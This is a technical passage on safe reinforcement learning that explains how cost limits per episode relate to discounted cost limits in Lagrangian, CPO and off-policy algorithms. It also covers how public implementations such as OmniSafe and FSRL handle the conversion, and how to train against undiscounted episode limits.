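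The limit becomes hard to enforce when the delayed harm alone is large enough to exceed it. If the corridor led to 40 violations that began 600 steps later, their discounted cost at the entrance would be 0.08, and λ would have to exceed 12 before the robot turned away. By then the robot would have given up nearly every other risk, including many worth taking, and errors in the critic can easily hide a signal as small as 0.08. If λ keeps rising while the episode cost stays the same, the designer should suspect harm beyond the critic's effective horizon.

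The cost can also stay above the limit for other reasons. For example, training may miss the target that the multiplier sets. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests on a navigation task called PointGoal1, the final policies of two on-policy Lagrangian methods, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, had mean episode costs of 47 and 55, against a limit of 25.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

At each update, CPO solves a small optimisation problem instead of slowly adjusting a multiplier. It looks for the policy with the best predicted reward among those that keep predicted cost within the limit and stay inside a trust region, the set of policies close to the current one. CPO measures closeness by the average KL divergence, which reflects how much the action probabilities have changed.

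In the theory of Achiam and colleagues, the cost constraint on the new policy is

J_C + (average cost advantage) / (1 − γ_c) ≤ d

where J_C is the discounted cost of the current policy and the average gives a state at step t a weight proportional to γ_c^t. The algorithm approximates this by c + b · (change in parameters) ≤ 0. The offset c is J_C − d, and b is the gradient of the advantage term. Every part of the published constraint therefore refers to discounted cost, and c and b are on the same scale. CPO's worst-case bound on violations also refers to discounted cost.

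To build in a safety margin, CPO also adds to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. It then constrains an upper bound on the original discounted cost, so the policy has to be somewhat safer than the limit requires.

The public implementations constrain something different. In OmniSafe's CPO code, the offset is the logged mean episode cost minus the cost limit. The advantage term is a plain batch mean of each cost advantage times the ratio of new to old action probability, with no γ^t and no factor 1/(1 − γ_c). FSRL's CPO code adds the change in a similar plain mean to a training cost statistic and subtracts the limit. FSRL's code for another algorithm, discussed below, divides the same limit by the number of steps in an episode to get a per-step limit. That only makes sense if the limit is an episode total, so the cost statistic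 in FSRL's CPO should also be an episode total.

CPO in these libraries therefore targets an undiscounted episode cost of 25, rather than the discounted cost of d in the paper. This is an improvement for late violations, but the code changes the offset without rescaling the advantage term to match, which affects how the algorithm behaves.

Suppose the mean episode cost is 35, so the offset is 10. By the approximation from the stationary average, an episode cost that is 10 lower requires an average cost advantage of about −10/1,000, or −0.01 per step. The code instead looks for a policy change that lowers the average advantage by 10, a thousand times too much. (Even the published factor of 100 would be too small by a factor of ten here, because it converts to discounted cost.)

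No update inside the trust region can achieve that. In FSRL the default KL limit is 0.01, and the code by default normalises the cost advantages to a standard deviation of 1. To first order, an update within a KL limit δ can change the average of such a quantity by at most √(2δ), which is √0.02, or about 0.14. The offset and the advantage term can therefore interact only if the mean episode cost is within about 0.14 of the limit. Outside this narrow band, the code takes one of two branches:

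- If the episode cost is below the limit, the code treats the whole trust region as safe and takes the step that is best for reward.
- If it is above the limit, the code treats the limit as out of reach and takes the step that reduces cost fastest, with no regard for reward.

The later check on the step does not change this. It rejects a step if the advantage term rises by more than the remaining slack. At an episode cost of 20 the slack is 5, and the advantage term can change by only 0.14, so it never exceeds the slack.

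CPO then turns cost reduction on above 25 and off below it. This can still hold the mean episode cost near 25, but the policy is likely to swing back and forth across the limit. Achiam and colleagues designed CPO to trade reward against cost carefully, which it does only inside the band. OmniSafe's class has the same mismatch, although the width of the band depends on the spread of its cost advantages. With a KL limit of 0.01, a gap of 10 would be within reach only if that spread were about 70, which is hardly possible when the discounted cost cannot exceed 100.

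Dividing the offset by the episode length corrects its scale, turning a gap of 10 into 0.01 per step. If the code also normalises the cost advantages, the offset must also be divided by their original standard deviation. Users can check for the problem without reading the code. OmniSafe logs which branch each update took as a number from 0 to 4, and if a run alternates between 0 and 3, the constraint is acting as a switch.

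### Off-policy methods and the replay buffer

Off-policy algorithms learn from a replay buffer, which stores past steps from older versions of the policy. Some are hybrids of the same kind as the on-policy methods. OmniSafe's SAC-Lagrangian trains the policy to minimise −Q + λ · Q_c over states from the buffer and, after a warm-up period, updates λ from the logged mean episode cost. FSRL's documentation describes its version as an "off-policy algorithm with on-policy Lagrangian". Like the on-policy hybrids, these methods hold the mean episode cost at the limit and have the same problem of short credit.

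Other off-policy methods take the cost from the critic. One is Constrained Variational Policy Optimization (CVPO). For each state in a batch, FSRL's implementation samples 16 actions from the old policy and gives more weight to those with high predicted reward and low predicted cost. It then updates the multiplier:

λ ← λ + step size × (average Q_c over states and weighted actions − converted limit)

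The converted limit is the original limit of 25 scaled down to the critic's units. In the running example, it is 2.5 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 1.25 at 0.98, the default for FSRL's CVPO agent. The code also caps λ at 20, so the constraint can stay violated indefinitely if violating it earns enough reward.

The algorithm holds the average discounted cost value over the batch at the limit. If the batch came from the current policy's stationary distribution, this would limit the cost rate and, with 1,000-step episodes, the episode cost. But two things prevent an exact match.

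The buffer contains states that the current policy would not visit. Suppose the current policy has a cost rate of 0.025, which gives an average value of 2.5 over its own states. If 30 per cent of the buffer comes from an early policy that sat in hazard zones, and the current policy would need ten unsafe steps to leave such a state, the value there is about 11.8 and the buffer average is 5.3. The multiplier rises although the policy meets the limit, and the robot becomes too cautious. The error can also go the other way. If half the buffer comes from an early policy that never left the clear floor, and the value of those states is 0.5, the buffer average does not reach 2.5 until the current policy's own average reaches 4.5, which corresponds to an episode cost of 45.

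Episodes of fixed length break the identity in another way, because a robot that starts afresh every 1,000 steps never settles into a stationary distribution. Adding up the Bellman equation over an episode of T steps gives the exact average:

average value = [episode cost + γ_c · (V_end − V_start)] / [T · (1 − γ_c)]

V_start is the critic's value at the first state, and V_end is the value the code assigns after the last step, which is zero if the code treats the time limit as a termination. The identity holds if the two are equal. If V_start is larger, the average understates the episode cost, and if V_end is larger, the average overstates it. The formula gives the following figures for three robots, assuming that the critic predicts perfectly and that the state shows how far the episode has gone.

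| When the robot is unsafe | Episode cost (limit 25) | Discounted cost from the start (limit 2.5) | Average value, time limit as termination (limit 2.5) | Average value, critic's prediction added at the end (limit 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily, on 2.5 per cent of steps | 25 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| The last 100 steps, in a hazard zone it would not leave | 100 | 0.01 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| The first 25 steps | 25 | 22.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

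The average value reflects late violations that the discounted cost from the start misses, but it gives little weight to early ones. A violation at step 0 raises the value of only one state, while a violation at step 900 raises the values of hundreds of earlier states. A robot could be unsafe on its first 79 steps and still have an average value below 2.5, although its episode cost would be more than three times the limit.

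*Feasible Actor-Critic* requires the discounted cost from every feasible starting state to be at most d, instead of limiting an average. A starting state is feasible if some policy can satisfy the limit from there. The algorithm uses a second neural network to learn a separate multiplier for each state. Formally, the constraint covers only states where an episode can begin, so late violations lose weight, as under any discounted limit. But the algorithm stores steps from the whole episode in a replay buffer. If the multiplier network learns from those states too, each one acts as a starting state, and a late hazard counts in full from the states just before it. A 30-step shortcut through a hazard zone would then break a discounted limit of 2.5 at step 500 just as it does at step 0. The effective constraint would be much stricter than a limit of 25 on the mean episode cost, which permits such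 a shortcut in most episodes as long as the average stays within the limit.

### Checking the answer with scripted costs

A short experiment can confirm a reading of the code, which can be hard to follow. The experiment replaces the environment's cost with a fixed schedule that does not depend on the robot's actions, and adds the step number to the robot's observations so that the critic can learn the schedule. Every policy then has the same cost, so old data in a replay buffer do no harm.

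In the first run, the cost is 1 on each of the last 100 steps and 0 before that. The episode cost is 100 and the average critic value is at least 10, but the discounted cost from the first step is below 0.01. If the multiplier falls to zero in this run, the algorithm constrains discounted cost from the first step. In the second run, the cost is 1 on each of the first 50 steps and 0 after that. The episode cost is 50 and the discounted cost from the first step is 39.5, but the average critic value is only about 1.1. An algorithm that raises its multiplier in both runs constrains episode cost, and one that raises it only in the first run constrains the average critic value. These predictions assume a limit of 25 for episode cost and 2.5 for the two discounted measures. If an algorithm applies the unconverted limit of 25 to the average critic value, its multiplier will fall in both runs.

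## Converting a cost limit from one measure to the other

An algorithm that constrains discounted cost, or the output of a cost critic, needs a smaller limit than the benchmark's 25. The usual way to find this limit is to assume that violations occur at a steady rate.

### The uniform-cost rule

Suppose an episode has T steps, the limit on episode cost is d, and a policy that just meets the limit spreads its cost evenly. Each step then has an expected cost of d/T. Step t has a weight of γ_c^t, so the discounted cost of this policy is

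converted limit = (d/T) · (1 + γ_c + … + γ_c^(T−1)) = d · (1 − γ_c^T) / (T · (1 − γ_c))

In the running example, the average cost per step is 0.025 and the weights sum to almost exactly 100, which gives the limit of 2.5 used so far.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* derives the same formula in an appendix, starting from a limit on the share of dangerous steps. The designer allows 10 per cent of steps to be dangerous, or 100 in an episode of 1,000. The paper drops γ_c^T, which is tiny for long episodes, and gets a discounted limit of 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. It explicitly assumes that dangerous steps occur uniformly in the sampled data.

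The paper's experiments allow a rough check of this number. On the Point-Button task, the critic values of the baseline, TRPO-Lagrangian, ended up clustered around 10 over the states in a batch, and its policies were unsafe on 10.5 per cent of their steps. The two figures agree, as the average over stationary states would predict, though the rate varied widely between the five training runs (a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points). The paper's own algorithm finished at 6.4 per cent, but this is little evidence about the conversion, because the algorithm applies the limit to each state separately and so has to stay well below it on average.

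For a limit of 25 in 1,000 steps, the rule gives the following values. The last column shows the most violations a policy can commit while still meeting the converted limit, if they all come at the end of the episode.

| Cost discount factor | Converted limit | Most violations that fit under it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.50 | 633 |
| 0.995 | 4.97 | 310 |
| 0.999 | 15.81 | 42 |
| 0.9999 | 23.79 | 26 |

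A wrong assumption about timing therefore matters far less at a higher discount factor. At 0.999, the worst policy exceeds the benchmark's limit by 17 violations, compared with 608 at 0.99. However, the critic then has to predict costs about 1,000 steps ahead, from noisier data.

### Matching the limit to the estimate

Dropping γ_c^T has a negligible effect when γ_c = 0.99. When γ_c = 0.999, it raises the converted limit from 15.81 to 25, and either value can be correct, depending on what the algorithm compares with the limit.

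If the algorithm adds up the discounted costs recorded in an episode, the full formula applies and the limit is 15.81. If it uses a critic whose training target includes a prediction after the time limit, the critic estimates the cost of a run that never ends. A robot with a steady cost rate of 0.025 then has a value of 0.025 / 0.001 = 25 in every state, so the limit is 25. If the code treats the time limit as a real ending and averages the critic's values over the whole episode, the values shrink as the end approaches. The average for the same robot is 9.21, so that is the limit.

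At a discount factor of 0.99, these three numbers are 2.50, 2.50 and 2.25, so confusing them makes little difference. It matters more at 0.999, where a limit of 15.81 on the infinite-horizon critic allows only about 16 evenly spread violations per episode. A limit of 25 allows about 40 if it applies to the recorded discounted sum, and about 68 if it applies to the average that treats the time limit as termination.

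In FSRL, the CVPO class converts the limit to the critic's units, but the CPO class does not need to because it works with episode totals. Another public implementation of CVPO includes off-policy baselines that update their multiplier from the critic's estimate, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. Those baselines also need a limit in the critic's units.

*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* uses both scales. Its algorithms update after only 10 steps in each of thousands of parallel simulations, so few updates coincide with the end of an episode. The paper therefore estimates the cost of a whole episode in one of two ways. The first uses the recorded costs of simulations at different stages of the task, and the paper compares this estimate with the benchmark's limit. The second uses the critic, and the paper compares this estimate with a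 limit on the critic's scale, for which it gives no formula.

### A limit that nobody converted

Suppose a designer wants at most 25 violations per 1,000-step episode and sets the cost limit to 25 in a program that constrains discounted cost with a discount factor of 0.99. A robot that is unsafe on a quarter of its steps has a discounted cost of 0.25 × 100 = 25, so it meets the limit with 250 violations per episode, ten times what the designer wanted. The same limit allows 126 evenly spread violations at a discount factor of 0.995 and 40 at 0.999.

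The effect of this mistake depends on the task. In the speed-limit task where an unconstrained agent had a cost of about 944, the agent's discounted cost is around 94, so a limit of 25 still forces it to slow down. The multiplier rises and the training log looks normal, but the final policy has an episode cost near 250. In a navigation task where an unconstrained robot averages 60 violations, the discounted cost is about 6. The constraint never binds, the multiplier falls to zero, and training produces an unconstrained agent. Together, a good reward, a multiplier stuck at zero, and a test cost above 25 are therefore signs of a missing conversion.

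The same arithmetic can help show whether a paper discounts its costs when the text is ambiguous. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* gives a formula for the estimate from recorded costs that multiplies each cost by a power of the discount factor, and it lists a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost limit of 25. Taken literally, this would allow 250 violations spread evenly over an episode. But CPO policies trained on this estimate, without any safety margin, finished with mean episode costs between 26 and 29 on two navigation tasks. The code almost certainly adds up these costs without discounting, which fits the paper's description of accumulating binary costs on the task's own scale.

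The reverse mistake is to convert a limit that needed no conversion. If an algorithm holds the mean episode cost at 2.5 instead of the allowed 25, the robot is unsafe on only one step in 400, but its reward will look poor next to those of methods that used the whole allowance.

### Converting with a known cost profile

The uniform-cost rule is a special case. If c̄_t is the expected cost at step t, then for any cost profile

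converted limit = d · (sum of γ_c^t · c̄_t) / (sum of c̄_t)

The fraction is the ratio of discounted cost to episode cost, which is also the average weight of a violation. It therefore depends only on when violations happen, not on how many there are. For example, doubling the cost at every step doubles both sums, so the ratio does not change.

With γ_c = 0.99 and a limit of 25 in 1,000 steps, different profiles give very different limits.

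| Cost profile | Ratio | Converted limit |
|---|---|---|
| Falls steadily to zero over the episode | 0.180 | 4.50 |
| Level | 0.100 | 2.50 |
| Zero for 50 steps, then level | 0.064 | 1.59 |
| Rises steadily from zero | 0.020 | 0.50 |
| Zero for 600 steps, then level | 0.0006 | 0.015 |

The robot whose first 50 steps are on clear floor reached an undiscounted episode cost of 39 under a discounted limit of 2.5. Lowering that limit to 1.59 brings its episode cost back to 25.

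The last row is correct but of little practical use. A limit of 0.015 is probably smaller than the error of a neural network that predicts costs between 0 and 100. It is also very strict about early violations, since a robot that commits one violation on its first step in 2 per cent of episodes exceeds it. When the ratio is this small, changing the discount factor will help more than changing the limit.

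A more basic problem with the formula is that it depends on the profile of the policy at the end of training, which nobody knows at the start.

### Measuring the ratio during training

A designer can estimate the ratio from the policy as it develops and correct the limit along the way:

1. Start with the limit from the uniform-cost rule, here 2.5.
2. Train for a while, then run the current policy for a batch of complete episodes.
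3. Compute the mean episode cost and the mean discounted cost of the batch, and divide the second by the first.
4. Set the discounted limit to 25 times this ratio, and go back to step 2.

If the discounted limit stops changing, the policy satisfies the limit the designer wanted. The discounted cost is then at most 25 times the ratio of the discounted cost to the episode cost, so dividing both sides by the discounted cost gives an episode cost of at most 25. This argument requires no assumption about the cost profile.

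The earlier task with hazards at both ends of the episode illustrates the loop. Under a discounted limit of 2.5, the robot kept about 3.6 early violations and all 400 late ones. The measured ratio is 2.5 / 404, or 0.0062, which lowers the limit to 0.155. Suppose the early violations earn less reward, so that the rising multiplier removes them first, and the late ones then thin out evenly. The robot meets the new limit with no early violations and 262 late ones. The next measurement gives a ratio of 0.0006 and a limit of 0.015, which allows 25 late violations. Three rounds are enough in this calculation, but the critic may not be precise enough to enforce the last limit.

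If an algorithm uses a critic average, the designer should measure that average instead of the discounted cost from the start of the episode. The designer computes it as the algorithm does, from the same buffer and with the same critic, and divides it by the mean episode cost from fresh rollouts. The resulting ratio corrects for old data in the buffer as well as for the timing of costs. In the earlier example, the buffer held many states from an early, unsafe policy, so the average was 5.3 although the current policy met the limit with a mean episode cost of 25. Multiplying the limit of 25 by the ratio 5.3 / 25 gives a converted limit of 5.3, so the multiplier stops rising while the policy meets the original limit.

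The loop should compute the ratio from the two batch means, because averaging per-episode ratios gives an episode with one violation as much weight as an episode with 200. An episode without violations has no ratio, and if the whole batch has no violations, the loop should leave the limit unchanged. The ratio is also a noisy estimate. For a robot with independent violations at a rate of 0.025, its standard error is about 9 per cent with 20 episodes and about 4 per cent with 100. Real violations come in clusters, which increases both errors.

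The ratio also changes as the policy changes. Early in training, a robot that wanders around its starting point may take hundreds of steps to reach the first hazard zone, while a trained robot may drive straight there and reach it at step 40, which raises the ratio. In other tasks learning lowers the ratio, for example when the robot first learns to avoid the hazards near its starting point and only later gets far enough to encounter others. The constraint can also change the ratio, because a rising multiplier first removes the violations that earn the least reward, and these may all occur in one part of the episode.

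Correcting the limit changes the policy, which in turn changes the ratio between discounted and undiscounted cost. If the designer resets the limit after every update, the Lagrange multiplier may never settle. It is safer to average the ratio over several measurements and let the multiplier settle before changing the limit again. The ratio from the last training batch may not hold for a new floor layout or a longer episode, where the same policy can have a different cost profile.

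### When episodes end early

The uniform-cost rule uses the episode length T, which depends on the policy in tasks where the robot can fall over or crash. For the walking robot that falls at step 100, setting T = 100 converts a limit of 25 on episode cost to 25 × 0.634, or about 15.8, which permits a violation on every fourth step. Using the nominal T of 1,000 gives a limit of 2.5, which permits about 4 violations before the robot falls.

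The right value of T depends on what the limit of 25 was meant to be. If it is a budget for each episode, however short, T = 100 is right. If the designer had a rate of 2.5 per cent in mind, the nominal length comes much closer, because it allows 4 violations in 100 steps, a rate of 4 per cent, while T = 100 allows 25 per cent. FSRL passes CVPO the step limit registered with the environment, not a measured episode length, so its limit doesn't loosen when the robot falls early.

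A designer who uses the measured episode length should expect the limit to tighten during training. Early on, when the robot falls within 100 steps, the limit is 15.8. As the robot learns to stay upright, the limit shrinks towards 2.5. A sudden rise in the multiplier at that stage may come from the tighter limit rather than from more dangerous behaviour.

Using the average episode length in the formula also gives the wrong limit. Suppose half of the episodes end at step 100 and half run to step 1,000, with the same cost rate throughout. The average length is 550, for which the formula gives a limit of 4.53. The actual ratio of the two costs gives 3.71. The formula overstates the limit because most of the violations come from the long episodes and have low weights. The measured ratio avoids this problem because it is calculated from whole episodes of any length.

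The documentation for the CVPO implementation, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, advises users to keep the number of steps in every episode fixed, because otherwise the critic's estimate and the episode cost can become unstable. Partly for this reason, the developers changed the environments so that an episode ends only at the step limit. This simplifies the conversion but changes the task, so costs from the modified environments aren't directly comparable with costs from the originals.

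### Limits on the probability of failure

Some designers want to limit the chance of any failure in an episode rather than the number of unsafe steps. Discounting distorts this limit too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) works out what a discounted limit means when failure is permanent, so the robot can fail only once. The cost is 1 at the moment of failure and 0 otherwise. A limit of δ on discounted cost is then equivalent to a limit of δ on the failure probability, averaged over horizons of different lengths. A horizon of h steps has a weight of (1 − γ_c) · γ_c^h in this average, so the average horizon is about 100 steps when γ_c = 0.99.

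The equivalence is exact, but it covers a much shorter period than the episode. If the robot fails with the same probability on every step, a discounted limit of 0.05 allows a failure probability of about 0.00053 per step, which adds up to a 41 per cent chance of failure over 1,000 steps. Keeping that chance at 5 per cent requires a discounted limit of about 0.0051. The uniform-cost rule gives 0.005, so it works well here, where failures come at a steady rate.

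Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound that holds regardless of when unsafe steps occur. They want a robot to stay within a set of safe states for a whole episode with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping the expected undiscounted episode cost at or below δ is enough. They build this limit into the cost by assigning −δ/T to each safe step and 1 − δ/T to each unsafe step, and they require the expected sum to be at most zero.

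With discounting, this constraint is the uniform-cost rule in another form. Moving the δ/T terms to the other side leaves the discounted count of unsafe steps on the left and the converted limit for an episode cost of δ on the right. Mestres and colleagues then ask how far the real probability can exceed δ when the violations are not evenly spread. They bound the undiscounted cost with the inequality between the two sums, and find that the chance of leaving the safe set is at most δ · κ, where

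κ = (1 − γ_c^T) / (T · (1 − γ_c) · γ_c^(T−1))

The excess over δ is at most δ · (T − 1) · (1 − γ_c) / (2 · γ_c^(T−1)). For a fixed episode length, it therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to T(1 − γ_c) as the discount factor approaches 1. In episodes of 1,000 steps with δ = 0.05, the bound on the failure probability is 5.3 per cent at a discount factor of 0.9999 and 8.6 per cent at 0.999. κ is about 30 at 0.995 and about 2,300 at 0.99, so in both cases the bound exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee.

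### Tightening the limit, and its price

Mestres and colleagues also correct this by dividing the built-in constant δ/T by κ, which makes the limit on the discounted count of unsafe steps δ · γ_c^(T−1). By the same inequality, a discounted limit of d · γ_c^(T−1) on the number of violations guarantees an episode cost of at most d, because the limit is calculated as if every violation happened on the last step.

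The tightened limit is stricter than necessary for policies whose violations come earlier. The table shows this limit for d = 25 and T = 1,000, and the episode cost it allows a robot that commits violations at a steady rate.

| Cost discount factor | Uniform-cost limit | Tightened limit | Steady violations allowed per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.50 | 0.0011 | 0.01 |
| 0.995 | 4.97 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
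| 0.999 | 15.81 | 9.20 | 14.6 |
| 0.9999 | 23.79 | 22.62 | 23.8 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot may commit only one violation in about 90 episodes, while the benchmark allows 25 per episode. No useful navigation policy is likely to meet the tightened limit. At 0.999, the tightened limit reduces a steady robot's allowance by about 40 per cent, which a designer might accept in return for a guarantee. At 0.9999, the reduction is almost zero.

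So the guarantee requires little sacrifice only when the discount factor is high enough to make learning harder. Mestres and colleagues still chose a factor below 1 for their robots because it worked better in practice when combined with a smoothed cost that discourages the robot from approaching the edge of the safe set. They also trained with biased cost estimates, and they describe their probabilistic guarantees as loose compared with the safety the trained robots achieved.

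*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* leaves the limit unchanged and raises the discount factor instead. The method learns treatment policies from hospital records and assigns a cost of 1 whenever a policy enters a combination of patient state and treatment that the records don't cover. The paper compares the discounted sum of this cost over infinitely many steps with the undiscounted sum over a fixed number of steps. The discounted sum also includes costs after those steps, but it discounts the costs within them. As the discount factor rises, the later costs add more and the earlier costs are reduced less. Above some threshold, the discounted sum is larger, so a limit on it is at least as strict as the same limit on the undiscounted sum.

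For a robot that incurs cost at a constant rate forever, the threshold is 1 − 1/T, or 0.999 for a 1,000-step episode. For a robot that drives into a hazard zone at step 900 and stays there forever, the threshold is lower, about 0.998, because so much of the cost comes after the episode ends.

The argument fails when a policy stops incurring cost. For example, a policy that commits one violation at step 500 and none afterwards has an episode cost of 1, but its discounted cost is below 1 for every factor below 1, so it has no threshold below 1. The paper takes the highest threshold over all the policies considered, and one such policy raises that maximum to 1. The result therefore shows that a suitable factor exists under certain conditions, but doesn't give a way to compute it. In a robot task that stops at the time limit, costs after the limit enter the calculation only through the critic's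 predictions, and only if the code adds those predictions after a truncation.

Raising the discount factor past the threshold to be safe, without converting the limit, can make the constraint ten times stricter than intended. With a critic that treats episodes as endless and a limit of 25, a robot that violates the constraint at a constant rate is allowed 25 violations per episode at a discount factor of 0.999, 12.5 at 0.9995 and 2.5 at 0.9999.

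A third kind of tightening accounts for noise in the cost estimate. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* adds to the estimate a margin for sampling error and a smaller correction for states left over from earlier policies, then compares the total with the limit. The margin shrinks as the number of parallel simulations grows. For CPO on a navigation task with 2,000 simulations and costs estimated from recorded data, the tightening cut the mean episode cost from 27.1 to 13.9, but it also cut the reward from 14.6 to 7.6. With 8,000 simulations, the cost fell from 27.0 to 21.2 and the reward only from 21.2 to 18.8.

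The margin was less reliable when the estimate came from the critic. With 8,000 simulations, the mean cost after tightening was still 26.9, above the limit of 25. The paper attributes this to critic errors that the margin doesn't cover. The margin accounts for sampling error, so it doesn't cover a wrong cost profile either. More simulations make the estimate of discounted cost more precise, but 2.5 is still the wrong limit for a robot whose violations come late.

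## Training against the undiscounted episode limit

A converted limit depends on when violations happen, which the designer has to guess or measure. The alternative is to train the algorithm on the undiscounted sum of costs in an episode. On-policy Lagrangian implementations already update the multiplier from the measured episode cost, but their cost critics still discount, so the policy update gives too little weight to harm that an action causes much later.

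### Raising the cost discount factor

The smallest change is to give cost its own discount factor and move it towards 1, while keeping the reward discount at 0.99. The form of the critic's training target does not change.

In the corridor from the earlier example, a reward of 1 at the entrance leads to 20 violations 300 steps later. At γ_c = 0.99, the robot turned away only when λ exceeded 1.12. At 0.999, the violations have a discounted cost of 14.7 at the entrance, so a λ of 0.07 is enough. The robot therefore gives up the corridor at a much lower λ than the 0.5 at which it stops cutting corners. It meets the limit with a loss of at most 1 in reward, compared with 7.5 when the critic used 0.99.

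Raising γ_c does much less for an algorithm that computes advantages with GAE, because GAE multiplies γ_c by a second parameter, often 0.95. If the critic doesn't foresee a violation 100 steps ahead, the violation has a weight of 0.2 per cent in the advantage of the action that caused it at γ_c = 0.99, and only 0.5 per cent at 0.999. Raising the second parameter to 0.99 as well increases the weight to 33 per cent. Sootla and colleagues list default settings for TRPO, PPO and CPO that include a separate discount factor and second parameter for safety, so a user of that code can change both without altering the reward problem.

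A higher discount factor can also correct a bad decision about whether to leave a dangerous area. Suppose a robot is in a cluttered area where it commits a violation on every fourth step if it stays. The way out takes 200 steps, all of them violations. At γ_c = 0.99, leaving has a discounted cost of 86.6 and staying forever has one of 25.4, so a robot that minimises discounted cost stays. At 0.999 the figures are 181 and 250, so it leaves. The proof by Ganai and colleagues generalises this comparison. It bounds the cost of leaving from above by assuming that every step on the way out has the largest possible violation, and the cost of staying from below by assuming that the smallest violations come at the widest gaps. As the factor approaches 1, the cost of staying grows without limit while the cost of leaving remains bounded.

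Training against the undiscounted limit makes the critic's prediction problem harder. The table shows the effect on the critic when a robot has an independent 2.5 per cent chance of a violation at each step and the code treats episodes as endless. The last column gives the number of exact Bellman updates needed to shrink an initial error to a hundredth of its size.

| Cost discount factor | Largest possible prediction | Prediction for this robot | Standard deviation of the discounted sum over 1,000 steps | Updates needed |
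|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 460 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 25 | 3.2 | 4,600 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 250 | 4.7 | 46,000 |

One extra violation soon after an action changes the discounted sum by about 1 at any discount factor. At 0.9999 the critic's prediction is 250, so an error of 1 per cent is 2.5, which is enough to hide that change. The prediction is also ten times the cost of a whole episode, because most of the violations it counts would come after the episode ends.

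A higher cost discount factor γ_c also creates a problem for methods that limit the size of each policy update. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the bound that justifies predicting a new policy's cost from the old policy's data. The bound includes the average cost advantage and a worst-case error proportional to γ_c / (1 − γ_c)² and to the size of the policy change. Raising γ_c from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies γ_c / (1 − γ_c)² by about 100, so the same guarantee would require updates about 100 times smaller. The bound is too loose at either value for choosing a step size, but it suggests that an update size tuned at 0.99 may be too large at 0.999.

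Experiments offer little help in choosing a discount factor. *SaFormer* compares only 0.99 and 1, and Agnihotri and colleagues report each baseline at whichever factor worked best for it. A reasonable starting point is the factor whose effective horizon equals the episode length, which is 0.999 for 1,000 steps. An algorithm that compares the critic's output with the limit must still convert the limit at that value.

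### A critic that knows how many steps are left

With γ_c = 1, the cost critic predicts the number of violations still to come in the episode. Write V_c(s, k) for the expected cost from state s with k steps left. Then

V_c(s, k) = expected cost now + expected V_c(next state, k − 1), with V_c(s, 0) = 0

The update still converges, although it no longer shrinks errors at every step. After one exact pass over all states, the values with one step left are correct, because they depend only on the cost of that step. The next pass corrects the values with two steps left, and after 1,000 passes every value is correct.

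The critic needs k as an input, for example as the number of steps left divided by 1,000. A robot that has driven into a hazard zone and will not leave has a future cost of 990 at step 10 and 10 at step 990, yet its observations at the two steps may otherwise be identical. Without k, the critic in effect models the end of the episode as a random event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 at each step. If the robot has a steady cost rate of 0.025 and its states look alike throughout the episode, the critic learns to predict a future cost of 25 in every state. This is exactly the value of an endless run at a discount factor of 0.999, so setting the factor to 1 has the same effect here as discounting at 0.999 with no episode limit.

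The condition V_c(s, 0) = 0 means that the code must treat the time limit as a true ending. The limit of 25 covers only violations within the 1,000 steps, so later ones don't count. Gymnasium instead recommends adding the critic's prediction after a truncation, which is good advice for a discounted reward with an arbitrary time limit. If the code does this for a cost critic without a clock, the steady robot's update becomes "value = 0.025 + value", which has no solution, and the predictions rise by 0.025 on every pass. If the critic has a clock, the error is harder to see. The code adds the network's output for zero steps left, an input that never gets a training target, and without discounting this arbitrary number passes back in full to every earlier step. The cost critic's target should therefore leave out the prediction at the time limit, even if the reward critic's target includes it.

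The policy also needs the current time step as an input. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the expected undiscounted cost over a fixed number of steps and note that such problems require time-dependent policies, although they omit time from their notation. If the robot enters the corridor at step 700 or later, the 20 violations that follow would begin after the episode has ended, so they are not counted. A robot that optimises the episode perfectly will therefore take the corridor whenever it can during the last 300 steps.

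Whether this is a fault depends on whether the task really ends at the time limit. Agnihotri gives the example of an image-generating diffusion model, which removes noise from a picture in a fixed number of steps. Nothing follows the last step, so a policy that ignores the time after it is correct. But if a delivery robot's simulator resets after 1,000 steps, the real robot will keep driving past that point and commit the 20 violations. Training against an undiscounted episode limit therefore matches the benchmark exactly but can teach behaviour that is unsafe in longer use.

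*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* uses one bound for both discounted and undiscounted cost sums. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the sum over H steps is at most 1 + γ_c + … + γ_c^(H−1). The paper allows γ_c = 1, which makes the bound 1,000 for 1,000 steps. The cost limit has to be on the same scale as the sum, so the benchmark's limit of 25 applies directly when γ_c = 1.

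The size of the paper's safety margin shows a practical advantage of the undiscounted sum. The estimate of an episode's cost adds up averages from groups of simulations at different stages of the episode. The margin for sampling error is

√(2S² · ln(2/δ) / E) + 7R · ln(2/δ) / (3(E − 1))

where E is the number of simulations, S² is the variance of their contributions to the estimate, R is the largest contribution possible, and δ is the accepted chance that the margin is too small. Suppose there are 8,000 simulations of 10 steps each, δ is 0.05, and violations occur independently on 2.5 per cent of steps. Without discounting the margin comes to about 2.6, a tenth of the limit of 25. At γ_c = 0.99 it comes to about 1.4, more than half of the limit of 2.5. Discounting puts nearly all the weight on the simulations that cover the first few hundred steps, and the rest of the data is almost wasted.

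Discounting therefore helps the algorithm judge a single action but makes its check of the limit noisier. The undiscounted sum's standard deviation of 4.9 is 20 per cent of its limit, while the discounted sum's 1.1 is 44 per cent of its limit. This is one reason why combining a discounted critic with an undiscounted multiplier update works as well as it does.

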